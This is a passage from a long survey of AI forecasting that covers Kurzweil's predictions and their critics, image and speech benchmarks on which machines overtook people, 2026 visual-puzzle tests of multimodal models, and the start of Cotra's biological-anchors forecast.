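Much of the gap comes from Kurzweil's generous reading of his own predictions. He had predicted that by 2009 people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marks this as true because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and carried phones in their pockets. He also counts predictions that were a few years late as essentially correct, arguing that he had specified decades. The independent percentages have problems too. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked a prediction of intelligent highways as false and its companion, that most local roads would remain conventional, as true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting no change. Nobody has a good estimate of what an ordinary informed guesser would have scored in 1999. Armstrong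 calls him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, which seems fair for his 2009 predictions and slightly generous for his 2019 ones.

The predictions about machine perception were more accurate than the total suggests, though they tended to come true late. Kurzweil expected people to dictate most text in 2009, but they didn't. A blogger at Econlib (2010) quoted Robert Fortner, who wrote that the accuracy of speech recognition had stopped improving in 2001, below human level. The blogger added that raw computing power is not enough to solve complex problems. Accuracy later improved, which Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, credits largely to bigger neural networks and more data, both of which required faster processors. Computing power therefore mattered, but researchers also had to find a method that could use it.

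Translation followed a similar course. Kurzweil had predicted telephones that translate speech by 2009. None was on sale in early June of that year, but he points out that several translation apps were on sale by December, including one for Spanish and English on the iPhone. An app for one pair of languages falls short of a telephone that lets strangers talk freely. A reader who commented on Armstrong's results around 2020 thought that translation in ordinary conversation had become real only in the previous few years, as had good transcription and live captions. By that account, Kurzweil's prediction was about a decade early.

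In vision, Kurzweil correctly predicted that palm-sized devices would read print aloud to blind people by 2009. His forecasts about what people would see were poor. He predicted that by 2009 glasses and contact lenses would project images onto the retina and provide "full immersion visual virtual reality". In 2010 he defended the retinal display prediction by citing military devices and a Japanese headset. The five predictions for 2019 that Armstrong's volunteers unanimously judged false all concerned virtual presence or virtual touch.

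### Hindsight and flattening curves

Kurzweil's wider case for acceleration uses milestones that come at shorter and shorter intervals, such as the first cells, the Cambrian explosion, *Homo sapiens*, the wheel and the World Wide Web. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) calls him a master of plots of such milestones but repeats a warning from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber about the selection of data. People know recent history in more detail, so someone listing milestones in 2001 would include the ten-year-old Web but might give a thousand years of early farming a single entry. Progress would then seem to be accelerating, regardless of what had happened.

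In the 2005 book Kurzweil plots fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and finds the same trend in all of them. This answers the charge that he picked the milestones to suit himself, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the compilers all looked back from about the same point in time. This objection applies less to the plot of 49 computers, since their speeds and prices are on record.

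A more common objection is that exponential growth ends. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food, and their numbers level off in an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil agrees that each computing technology follows such a curve, but argues that as one flattens, engineers turn to another. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Designers instead kept silicon and gained speed from parallel processors and specialised circuits. A successor did appear, as he predicted, but his argument did not guarantee that it would improve as fast as its predecessor. He also wrote in 1990 that chips use insignificant amounts of electricity, but the data centres that train AI now use significant amounts.

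Kurzweil has also narrowed the law, from "all of technology" in 2001 to only information technologies by 2010, though he defines these broadly enough to include medicine. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil thought that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In the United States it had been rising by about 0.2 years per year.

### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the Singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought scientists were unlikely to gain the necessary understanding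 by 2045 because of a "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. Data from faster computers and sharper scans may therefore grow exponentially while understanding grows slowly.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. His main reply is that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposes. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million, and only part of that describes the brain. He argues that the brain's trillions of connections must therefore come from learning and a much smaller design that repeats itself. He also argues that software is improving, and cites a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors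 accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

The genome argument limits the length of the instructions, but short instructions can be very hard to understand, especially when they work only inside a growing body. Allen and Greaves have been closer to right about the brain so far. Kurzweil expected an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, with help from brain scans, but neuroscientists have nothing close to one.

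But AI advanced without them. Today's most capable systems are neural networks that learned from huge collections of text and images, which is closest to Allen's option of building from scratch. Kurzweil had described something like this in 2001, when he predicted that by the 2010s computers would read and model documents on their own and could then work through all the world's literature. He thought copying the brain was the more compelling route, though.

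### Walsh on runaway growth

Kurzweil also believes that a machine that reaches human level will "necessarily soar past it". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, accepts that machines will surpass people, and in 2016 he expected this within 30 or 40 years. But he doubts that they will then improve themselves exponentially.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "singularity". Hutter relates an argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computers double in speed after every two years of research. Once the computers do the research themselves, the next doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Walsh points out that exponential growth never becomes infinite in a finite time. The function 2^t is finite at every date, unlike 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Kurzweil's double exponential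 also stays finite, as he acknowledges.

Walsh's simplest argument is that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Kurzweil's thresholds measure only speed, so this counts against reading them as dates for machine intelligence. Walsh also sees no reason why runaway growth should begin at human intelligence, which is one point on a long scale. Kurzweil, like Bostrom, answers that machines can copy skills from one another. That is a good reason to expect machines to overtake people, but copying spreads existing skills and doesn't by itself create better ones.

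Being good at a task also does not make a system good at improving how it learns. Walsh observes that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition without improving deep learning itself, which people still did by hand. This described the systems of 2016, and later ones could differ. His argument from computational complexity is more lasting. If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with every item added to it, doubling computing power each year lets a machine handle only one more item a year. He grants that approximate methods often avoid the worst cases.

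Walsh's argument from diminishing returns depends on how fast the gains shrink, which nobody knows. Suppose a system first improves by half its original ability, then by a quarter, then by an eighth, and so on. It can improve forever without reaching twice its original ability. If each gain were instead nine tenths of the one before, the system would approach six times its original ability, and if the gains didn't shrink at all, its ability would grow without limit. He thinks the record of AI research points to shrinking gains, but he doesn't estimate the rate.

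## Recognition tests on which machines passed people, 2011 to 2018

Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the speed of computers and assumed that good perception would follow. By 2011 programs were good enough for researchers to compare them directly with people, by giving both the same pictures and counting the mistakes.

### The traffic sign contest

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark was a contest held at a neural-network conference in California in August 2011. Its organisers, from Bochum and Copenhagen, filmed about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany and cut the signs out of the video. The resulting dataset, described in *Man vs. Computer* by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, has 51,840 pictures in 43 classes, with 30 pictures of each physical sign taken as the car approached it. The smallest pictures are 15 pixels across. The organisers had labelled 70 classes but dropped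 any with fewer than nine usable signs, which excluded rare signs. Programs learned from about three quarters of the pictures and were scored on the remaining 12,630.

The organisers measured human performance in two ways. First they divided the test pictures among 32 people, about 400 each, so that only one person judged each picture. Each person saw the original, an enlargement and a version with more contrast, then clicked one of 43 buttons. Together they got 98.84% right. Since some people might have been given harder pictures than others, the organisers then gave eight people the same 500 practice pictures and asked the best performer to classify all 12,630 test pictures over several sessions. That person got 99.22% right.

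The winning program came from IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory where Jürgen Schmidhuber led the team. Sources differ slightly on its score. Schmidhuber (2021), in the anniversary essay *2011*, gives error rates of 0.56% for the program and 1.16% for people. Stallkamp and colleagues give 99.46% and 98.84% correct, which are error rates of 0.54% and 1.16%. The program's two scores differ by two or three pictures. Schmidhuber, Ciresan and colleagues reported the 0.56% figure in the week of the contest, in *Fast Deep/Recurrent Nets for AGI Vision*. None of these accounts explains the small correction.

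The program made half as many errors as the average person, but only about 30% fewer than the best one. It also won on just some of the signs:

| Type of sign | Program, % correct | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 97.63 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.93 |
| End of a restriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 98.89 |
| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89 | 100.00 | 99.72 |
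| Danger | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.67 |
| Unique shapes, such as stop signs | 99.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Speed limit signs accounted for more than 70% of the best person's errors, mostly because the digits were too small to read. This person made no mistakes on pictures larger than 45 pixels. The program did worse on the closest signs, where motion had blurred the image. A driver usually sees a sign grow as the car approaches, so the program's advantage was mainly on pictures that a driver could misread at first and correct later.

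Stallkamp and colleagues calculate that a gap this large between the program and the best person would arise by chance about once in 70 times. Their calculation treats every picture as independent, but the test set has 30 pictures of each sign and therefore only 421 signs. One overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the program's errors, so changing a few signs could have changed the margin considerably.

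The conditions of the human test can also affect the scores. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes a preliminary online round in which the IDSIA program got 98.98% right and 36 people scored about the same. (The paper prints 99.81% for people but ranks them below a program with 98.97%, so the figure is probably a misprint for 98.81%.) The software moved on at the first click, and some participants reported that accidental double-clicks had counted as mistakes.

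Later programs did better. One network scored 99.71%, with about 37 errors, on the organisers' leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results*. The task is now a standard exercise for students, and cameras that read speed limits are common in new cars.

### How the program worked

The IDSIA program consisted of 25 convolutional neural networks. The first layer of each network slides 100 small filters over a picture of 48 by 48 pixels. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and produces a map of where that pattern occurs. The next layer keeps only the strongest response in each two-by-two block, so the pattern's exact position matters less. Two more rounds of filtering and shrinking pick out larger and more complex patterns, and the last layer gives a probability for each of the 43 classes.

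The filters start as random numbers, and the program adjusts them slightly after each training picture to reduce its error. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, also shifted, rotated and rescaled the pictures at random during training, so that the networks would not learn irrelevant details. They prepared the pictures in five ways, mostly by adjusting the contrast, and trained five networks on each version. The program averages the outputs of all 25 networks to get its answer.

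Kunihiko Fukushima had described the basic design of these networks in 1979, and by the late 1980s researchers were training them from examples. Schmidhuber says the only really important task left was to make known techniques much faster. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes his team's version for graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. It ran 50 to 100 times faster than ordinary serial code on a standard computer.

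Training all 25 networks took 37 hours on four graphics cards, though Stallkamp and colleagues give about 50 hours, at two hours per network. At the quoted speedup, one ordinary processor would have needed 10 to 20 months. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that such a processor was more than 60,000 times faster than a personal computer from 1991, so the older computer would have needed at least 50,000 years. These training times are good evidence for Moravec's claim that slow computers had held back machine vision.

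Using the trained program takes much less computation than training it. The sizes of the layers imply that the 25 networks together need about 6 × 10^9 operations to classify one picture, which would take about six seconds on a computer with the power that Moravec assigned to the retina.

Computing power only partly explains the networks' success. They also needed tens of thousands of labelled pictures, which the organisers collected in 2010. A simple statistical classifier that needed very little computing got 95.68% right. The networks' extra computing was worthwhile because it cut the remaining errors by a factor of eight.

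### ImageNet

ImageNet is a much broader test, with photographs in 1,000 categories. A program may make five guesses per photograph and scores if one of them is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) traces the best error rate from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won, and 4.5% in 2015 with a much deeper network, ResNet. (Later methods could match AlexNet with far less compute.)

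The human error rate usually quoted, 5.1%, comes from one person. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, tested two annotators who had practised on a few hundred photographs. The better one labelled 1,500 photographs and produced the 5.1% figure. The other, who had practised less, labelled 258 and got about 12% wrong. With a sample of 1,500, the 95% confidence interval around 5.1% is roughly 4.0 to 6.2%. ResNet's 4.5% falls inside that range, though a group of such networks reached 3.57% in the 2015 contest, just below it.

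AI Impacts also gave the test to five untrained people, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. Machines passed them in 2012 and the practised annotator in 2015. Many of the categories are dog breeds, so someone who hasn't studied them can see a photograph clearly and still name the breed wrong.

By 2022 the best programs labeled about 91% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a single guess. Many of the remaining errors involve wrong or ambiguous labels. Developers of the leading general models of 2025 and 2026 rarely report ImageNet scores.

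### Conversational speech and faces

In October 2016 a Microsoft team announced human parity in transcribing telephone calls. Professional transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong in Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers on set topics, and 11.3% in CallHome, where friends and relatives talk freely. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%. A few months later IBM had transcribers do the same test with more careful checking, and their best results were 5.1% and 6.8%. IBM's own system got 5.5% and 10.3%, so people were still well ahead on calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft reached 5.1% on Switchboard in August 2017, but most of the speakers in that test also appear in the training recordings.

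Speech recognition has since become reliable enough for routine captions and dictation. In 2025 the leading systems on Hugging Face's public leaderboard had average error rates of 5 to 6% across a mix of recordings, but about 10% on meetings. Systems still have difficulty when several people talk at once, far from the microphone.

The face-matching study used a stronger human baseline than any of these. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips of the US standards institute NIST and his colleagues asked 57 forensic face examiners, whose work includes comparing faces for the courts, to judge whether each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. The examiners had three months and could use their own tools. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen pair showing one person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two people, so guessing gives 0.5. The median examiner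 scored 0.93, the median student 0.68 and the best of four programs 0.96.

With only 20 pairs, a couple of changed ratings could reverse the order of examiner and program. The other programs are more informative, since one from 2015 matched the students and the one that matched the examiners was from 2017. The date when programs caught up with people therefore again shifts by two or three years depending on which people are the baseline. Combining the best program's ratings with one examiner's worked better than combining two examiners' ratings.

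In NIST's continuing tests of face recognition, the leading programs now miss well under 1% of matches between good photographs, even when set to allow only one false match in a million comparisons. Poor pictures, such as those from surveillance cameras, still cause many more errors.

### Schmidhuber's extrapolation

Schmidhuber (2007) had expected results of this kind. In *2006*, an essay on the next 25 years of AI, he attributed much of the progress since 1990 to hardware and saw few fundamental advances in algorithms over that time. He predicted that faster computers would make many difficult tasks easy "without even fundamentally changing the algorithms", including pattern recognition that factories still paid people to do. The sign contest fits this prediction well, because it was won five years later with a design from 1979. His team later built networks that find defects in steel.

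He based his dates on the price of computing. In 2006 he expected computers to become about 1,000 times faster per decade. By common estimates, supercomputers then had roughly 1% of a brain's power, so those of 2031 would have the power of 10,000 brains. By 2017, in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he had lowered the rate to a factor of 10 every five years, or 100 per decade, and said it had held since Konrad Zuse's computer of 1941. This lengthens the doubling time from one year to 18 months.

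The later rate fits better. At the earlier rate, supercomputers would have become a million times faster in the 20 years to 2026. El Capitan, which led the world ranking in late 2025, is about 7,000 times as fast as Blue Gene/L, the leader in 2005.

In 2017 the largest networks of the kind Schmidhuber used for speech and text had about a billion connections, and he put the human cortex at more than 100,000 billion. Closing that gap takes a factor of 10^5:

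5 steps of 10× × 5 years = 25 years

Schmidhuber expected cheap networks as large as the cortex by about 2042. With the doubling times that Epoch AI found for the price-performance of chips, 1.7 to 2.5 years, the date becomes 2045 to 2058. Schmidhuber adds that a few decades later a cheap computer may match all 10 billion human brains, which he estimates do at most 10^30 operations a second together. But a graphics card of 2017 did about 10^13, and at his rate a further 10^17-fold increase takes 85 years, until about 2102. His estimate of a few decades is right only if brains do far fewer operations than his upper limit.

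Developers have increased the size of networks faster than he predicted by spending more. Models with a trillion connections were available by 2025, a thousandfold increase in eight years. Falling prices alone would have allowed about a fortyfold increase. These models are not cheap, and they use a different design from the one he extrapolated.

Schmidhuber wrote in 2017 that a network which learns from labelled examples is "not sufficient for a true AI". He expected general intelligence to come from systems that set their own goals and experiment out of curiosity. In an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions* (2012), he called his winning networks passive learners because they take in a whole picture at once, while people move their eyes to the informative parts.

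Others predicted a date more directly from the test results. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) extrapolated from recent progress in deep learning and found a "reasonably high probability" of human-level AI within five to ten years. Ten years have passed, and researchers still disagree about whether any system qualifies as human-level.

### Pictures unlike the training set

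A test score supports such forecasts only if the ability carries over to other pictures. The sign program had to choose one of 43 classes, so it could not give a correct answer for a rare sign or a shop advertisement. Its confidence scores did help identify likely mistakes. When Cireşan and colleagues excluded the 6.67% of pictures with the lowest confidence, the program made one mistake on the rest. This method works for blurred signs within the 43 classes, but they did not test it on objects outside them.

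The same report shows that the networks' better-than-human reading of traffic signs did not extend to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The team's networks set a record on it with an error rate of 11.21%, but they still mistook some birds for planes, and people could easily identify almost all the pictures the networks got wrong.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the originals. Their ranking stayed roughly the same, so the original test had identified the better programs, but its scores had overstated how well they would do on new photographs. When Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues trained five people to label both sets, the people did equally well on each. No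 program matched the best of the five until 2020, five years after the date usually given for superhuman performance on ImageNet.

Distortion caused larger failures. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of visual noise could beat people at recognizing pictures with that noise, but did very badly with another kind that looks much the same to a person. That year, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. A driver would still have recognized the sign, but a network classified it as a speed limit sign in 85% of the frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had calculated the stickers' positions to fool that network, so ordinary graffiti would rarely cause so many errors.

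Later networks narrowed these gaps, largely because they were trained on far more pictures, of more varied kinds. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) was trained on 400 million pictures and their captions, without ImageNet's labels. One version matched an older ResNet on ImageNet, at 76% with a single guess, but recognised 60% of sketches of the same categories, compared with the ResNet's 25%. Also in 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested a range of models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including silhouettes, sketches and noisy photographs, and the best models beat people on most of them. The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so this was another low baseline. People and models tended to fail on different pictures, though the models trained on the most data made more humanlike mistakes.

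## General models on children's visual puzzles, 2026

The networks that beat people between 2011 and 2018 each did one job, such as naming traffic signs. A multimodal model, which takes in images as well as text, will attempt almost any question about a picture. By late 2025 the best of these models scored above 90% on university-level questions with diagrams but failed at puzzles from children's books.

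Moravec described this kind of mismatch in his 1988 book. He wrote that it is fairly easy to give computers an adult's skill at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the 1980s, but the idea became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving the senses and movement for up to a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The brain performs the older skills very efficiently, and they feel effortless because they are mostly unconscious. Reasoning feels hard only because people are new to it. If he is right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computing it requires.

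The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on, and doesn't predict which problems will be hard for machines. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines attract little research, so the surprising cases are overrepresented.

### BabyVision

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the perception half of the paradox with 388 picture puzzles. They picked about 100 example pictures from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar ones. They discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer. The puzzles are of 22 types, in four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines, understanding solid objects, and completing patterns.

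In one puzzle, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core each to one of three coloured bins, and the solver has to say which bin each item goes into. In another, an arrow points at a solid structure, and the solver has to choose which of several drawings shows the view from that side.

Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and got 94.1% right. Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a shorter version of 20 puzzles in a 45-minute class period. Three-year-olds can't read, so an adult presumably read them the questions. The comparison by age is rough because all the children came from a single school population and each puzzle is worth five percentage points.

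The best model at publication, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7% on the full test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%. About a third of the questions are multiple choice, and the published examples have three or four options. If the rest are similar, guessing on those questions alone would score 9 to 12% overall, not far below Claude's score. On the short version, Gemini beat the average three-year-old but was about 20 points, or four puzzles, behind six-year-olds. Most of the other models scored well below the three-year-olds.

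| Type of puzzle | Adults, % correct | Best commercial model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks in a stack | 100 | 20.5 |
| Find the identical figures | 80 | 26.5 |
| Solve a maze | 95 | 30.0 |
| Find where each line leads | 89.5 | 31.6 |
| Unfold a cube | 77.8 | 41.7 |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 |
| Continue a rotating pattern | 100 | 70.0 |
| Follow a curve through crossings | 100 | 83.3 |

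On the puzzles in the last row, Gemini got 83.3% and GPT-5.2 55.6%, but most other models scored zero or close to it. The percentages imply that the test has only nine puzzles of this type, so one puzzle can change a score by 11 points. The evidence of weakness is stronger for counting blocks, because every model did badly. The solver has to infer the blocks hidden behind others, which a list of the visible blocks would leave out.

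These results fit Moravec's paradox only partly. Chen and colleagues chose puzzles that depend on looking and removed those that depend on knowledge, where models are strong, so some of the gap comes from that selection. Humans also did not evolve to unfold paper cubes, and adults scored lowest on those puzzles. Models are good at recognising objects, which is a much older skill. Following a contour past an obstacle is probably the task in the test closest to an ancient skill, and the paradox held for most models on it.

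Their high exam scores also don't measure vision alone. Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with pictures. But Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model could score 42.9% without seeing any pictures, by using clues in the text and what it already knew.

### Why the models failed

A typical multimodal model cuts a picture into small square patches. A network called a vision encoder turns the patches into tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same format the model uses for pieces of words. The language model processes the picture's tokens along with the question, and usually writes out its reasoning before answering. Spatial detail can get lost when the encoder compresses the patches or when the model reasons about the picture in words.

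Chen and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of putting images into words, which they call a "verbalization bottleneck". A short description such as "a red car on a road" can capture most of what matters in many photographs, but no short description captures the exact curve of a jigsaw piece. In its written reasoning on the bins puzzle, for example, Gemini described the cup's line as curving down, running along the bottom and going up to the green bin, but the line led to the blue one. Gemini had switched lines at a crossing, and it also matched the apple core to the wrong bin. On a missing-piece puzzle, it compared the candidates' "shoulders" and "necks" and chose the wrong shape.

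Such transcripts are suggestive, but a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. A training experiment by Chen and colleagues is more informative. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model from Alibaba, on 1,400 similar puzzles. The model attempted each puzzle ten times, and the training reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1 to 17.9%, with gains of about six points in three of the four groups, but its score on line-following puzzles fell from 10.8 to 9.6%. They think this is because better verbal reasoning doesn't help much with a line that is hard to describe. That would explain the pattern, though the drop is about one puzzle.

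To avoid words altogether, they also asked three image generators to draw the answers to 280 adapted puzzles. All three scored zero on mazes and on tracing lines, and the best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% overall. If words were the main obstacle, drawing a route through a maze should have been easier than describing it, so the result suggests that the generators had trouble seeing the route in the first place. It doesn't rule out words as the main obstacle for the earlier models, because the generators are different models doing a different test.

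In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the failures to the patches, which may break a continuous line into pieces that the model fails to rejoin. They also found that models relied on prior knowledge over the picture, often counting four legs on a cat shown with five. No one has directly tested either explanation, for example by giving the same language model several different encoders and comparing the results.

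### Scores after January

BabyVision scores rose quickly during 2026, though developers reported them under two conditions. The models Chen and colleagues tested had only the picture and the question. Many later scores come from models that could also write and run programs, usually in Python. A program can enlarge a corner of the picture, count patches of one colour or search a maze for a way out.

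Alibaba's Qwen team published scores both with and without Python when it released its open model Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports only scores with Python, for Moonshot's own model and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | Without tools, % | With code, % | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7 | | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6 | | Qwen |
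| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | | Qwen |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 81.2 | Moonshot AI |
| GPT-5.5 | | 83.6 | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K3 | | 85.7 | Moonshot AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 88.9 | Moonshot AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 90.5 | Moonshot AI |

Without tools, the best score in the table rose by 16 points between January and August but was still 28 points below the adults' score. With code, Claude Fable 5 came within four points of the adults. Moonshot's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are probably not inflated, since it had no reason to flatter its competitors, but they aren't those companies' own results.

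Running code raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 20 points and Qwen3.7-Plus's by only six, although the two scored almost the same without it. The larger gain shows that the pictures contained information that Qwen3.8-27B had failed to use unaided. It doesn't show whether the model saw better once code had enlarged the picture, or whether a program analyzed the picture for it. That distinction matters a great deal for claims about machine vision, though not to someone who only wants a maze solved.

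Training on similar puzzles may also explain part of the rise. The BabyVision questions have been public since January, and any developer can collect more of the same kind, as Chen and colleagues did. The BabyVision score without tools rose by 37 points from Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B. Between the same two models, by Qwen's own figures, the score rose from 84.1 to 85.9 on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs, and from 62.5 to 65.5 on ERQA, which tests the visual reasoning a robot needs. A general improvement in visual perception should have raised these scores more, at least on ERQA, where there was plenty of room to improve.

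Results from outside the AI laboratories are mixed. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, runs its own tests. Its *Qwen3.7 Plus vs Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) shows counting scores rising from 50.0 for the older model to 81.1 for the newer one, Alibaba's largest, and visual reasoning scores rising from 39.7 to 75.9. Progress on basic vision therefore isn't confined to BabyVision. But in Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026), Kimi K3 scores only 46.0 on counting, compared with 71.6 for Google's model. Kimi K3's 85.7% on BabyVision would have suggested a better result.

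### Whether larger models see better

KidVis appeared at about the same time as BabyVision and tested more directly whether scale helps. Its ten tasks, of 50 questions each, include reading clocks, finding numbers in order on a scrambled grid, fitting jigsaw pieces and tracing tangled lines. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100. The best of 20 models, GPT-5, scored 67.3, doing worst at following lines and best at visual memory. Three children are too few to establish what is normal for that age, but testing a few more would be unlikely to close a gap this large.

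Wang and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three open families. Size here means the number of parameters, the values a network adjusts during training.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | KidVis scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4, 8, 30 | 34.3, 38.6, 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4, 8, 14, 38 | 31.7, 30.3, 34.1, 33.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8, 72, 110 | 23.8, 30.1, 29.8 |

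They call this a "Scaling Law Paradox", and suggest that the language part of a bigger model overrides the visual part, producing answers that sound sensible but don't match the picture. The evidence for a decline is weak. The drop in the Qwen family from 8 to 30 billion parameters amounts to only about a dozen questions out of 500, and the two models have different designs. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the 8-billion model is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. The 30-billion model is a mixture of experts and uses only about 3 billion per token, fewer than the 8-billion model.

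A flat trend is easier to defend, because adding parameters clearly did little to raise the dense Qwen3-VL models' scores on BabyVision at the sizes tested. The models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 14.6, 13.1 and 17.4%, so an eightfold increase in size added 2.8 percentage points, or slightly less than one point per doubling. At that rate, reaching the adults' score would take about 80 more doublings. This is not a forecast, because test scores tend to rise slowly and then steeply.

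One possible reason is that developers can enlarge a model without enlarging the part that processes images. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its vision encoder has only 401 million, about one in 7,000. Using code, it scores 85.7% on BabyVision, almost the same as Qwen3.8-27B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters.

The rapid gains of 2026 support Wang and colleagues' view of model size but count against their suggestion, shared by Chen and colleagues, that better basic vision might require new architectures. Without tools, Qwen3.8-27B scored more than twice as high as a predecessor of the same size, even though Qwen describes the newer model as built on the architecture of an earlier generation, Qwen3.5. The improvement came mostly from training or from how the model reasons before it answers.

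Compute may still matter, because a developer can use more of it without making the model larger, either by training on far more examples or by letting the model reason for longer. KidVis varied only the number of parameters, so its results can't separate the effect of training compute from that of better data and methods. To measure the effect of training compute, someone would have to train the same model with several amounts of it and test each version on the same puzzles, without tools.

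## Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s was also based on training compute. Ajeya Cotra wrote it in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Carlsmith studied the brain. Moravec and Kurzweil had compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, Cotra instead estimated the total compute needed to train a system with a brain's abilities, which is a vastly larger number. Her median date was about 2050.

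The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that the foundation had asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. She chose to forecast "transformative" AI instead, meaning software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, from 2 or 3% a year to 20 or 30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. A program could outdo people at every visual task without meeting this economic test.

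### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra started from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the figure Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. She assumed engineers would produce a less efficient design than evolution had, so she allowed 10^16 FLOP per second of the model's experience. A network using that much computation would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Existing networks had needed more data as they grew, and from that trend she inferred that this one would need somewhat fewer than 10^15 training examples.

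training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

She called the number of seconds per example the horizon length. It measures how long the model acts before it gets feedback on its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that learns to run a company might get none for months. With one second per example, training takes about 10^16 × 1 × 10^15 = 10^31 FLOP, and every tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies this by ten.

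Cotra didn't know the right horizon, or whether this was the right way to use the brain, so she spread her probability over several "anchors". Ahuja and Schmidt, who re-examined one of them in 2023, count six anchors in total.

| Anchor | Assumption | Training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does in about 30 years | 10^24 | 5% |
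| Neural network, short horizon | An example lasts 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 to 10^34 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | An example lasts 17 minutes to 12 days | 10^34 to 10^37 | 30% |
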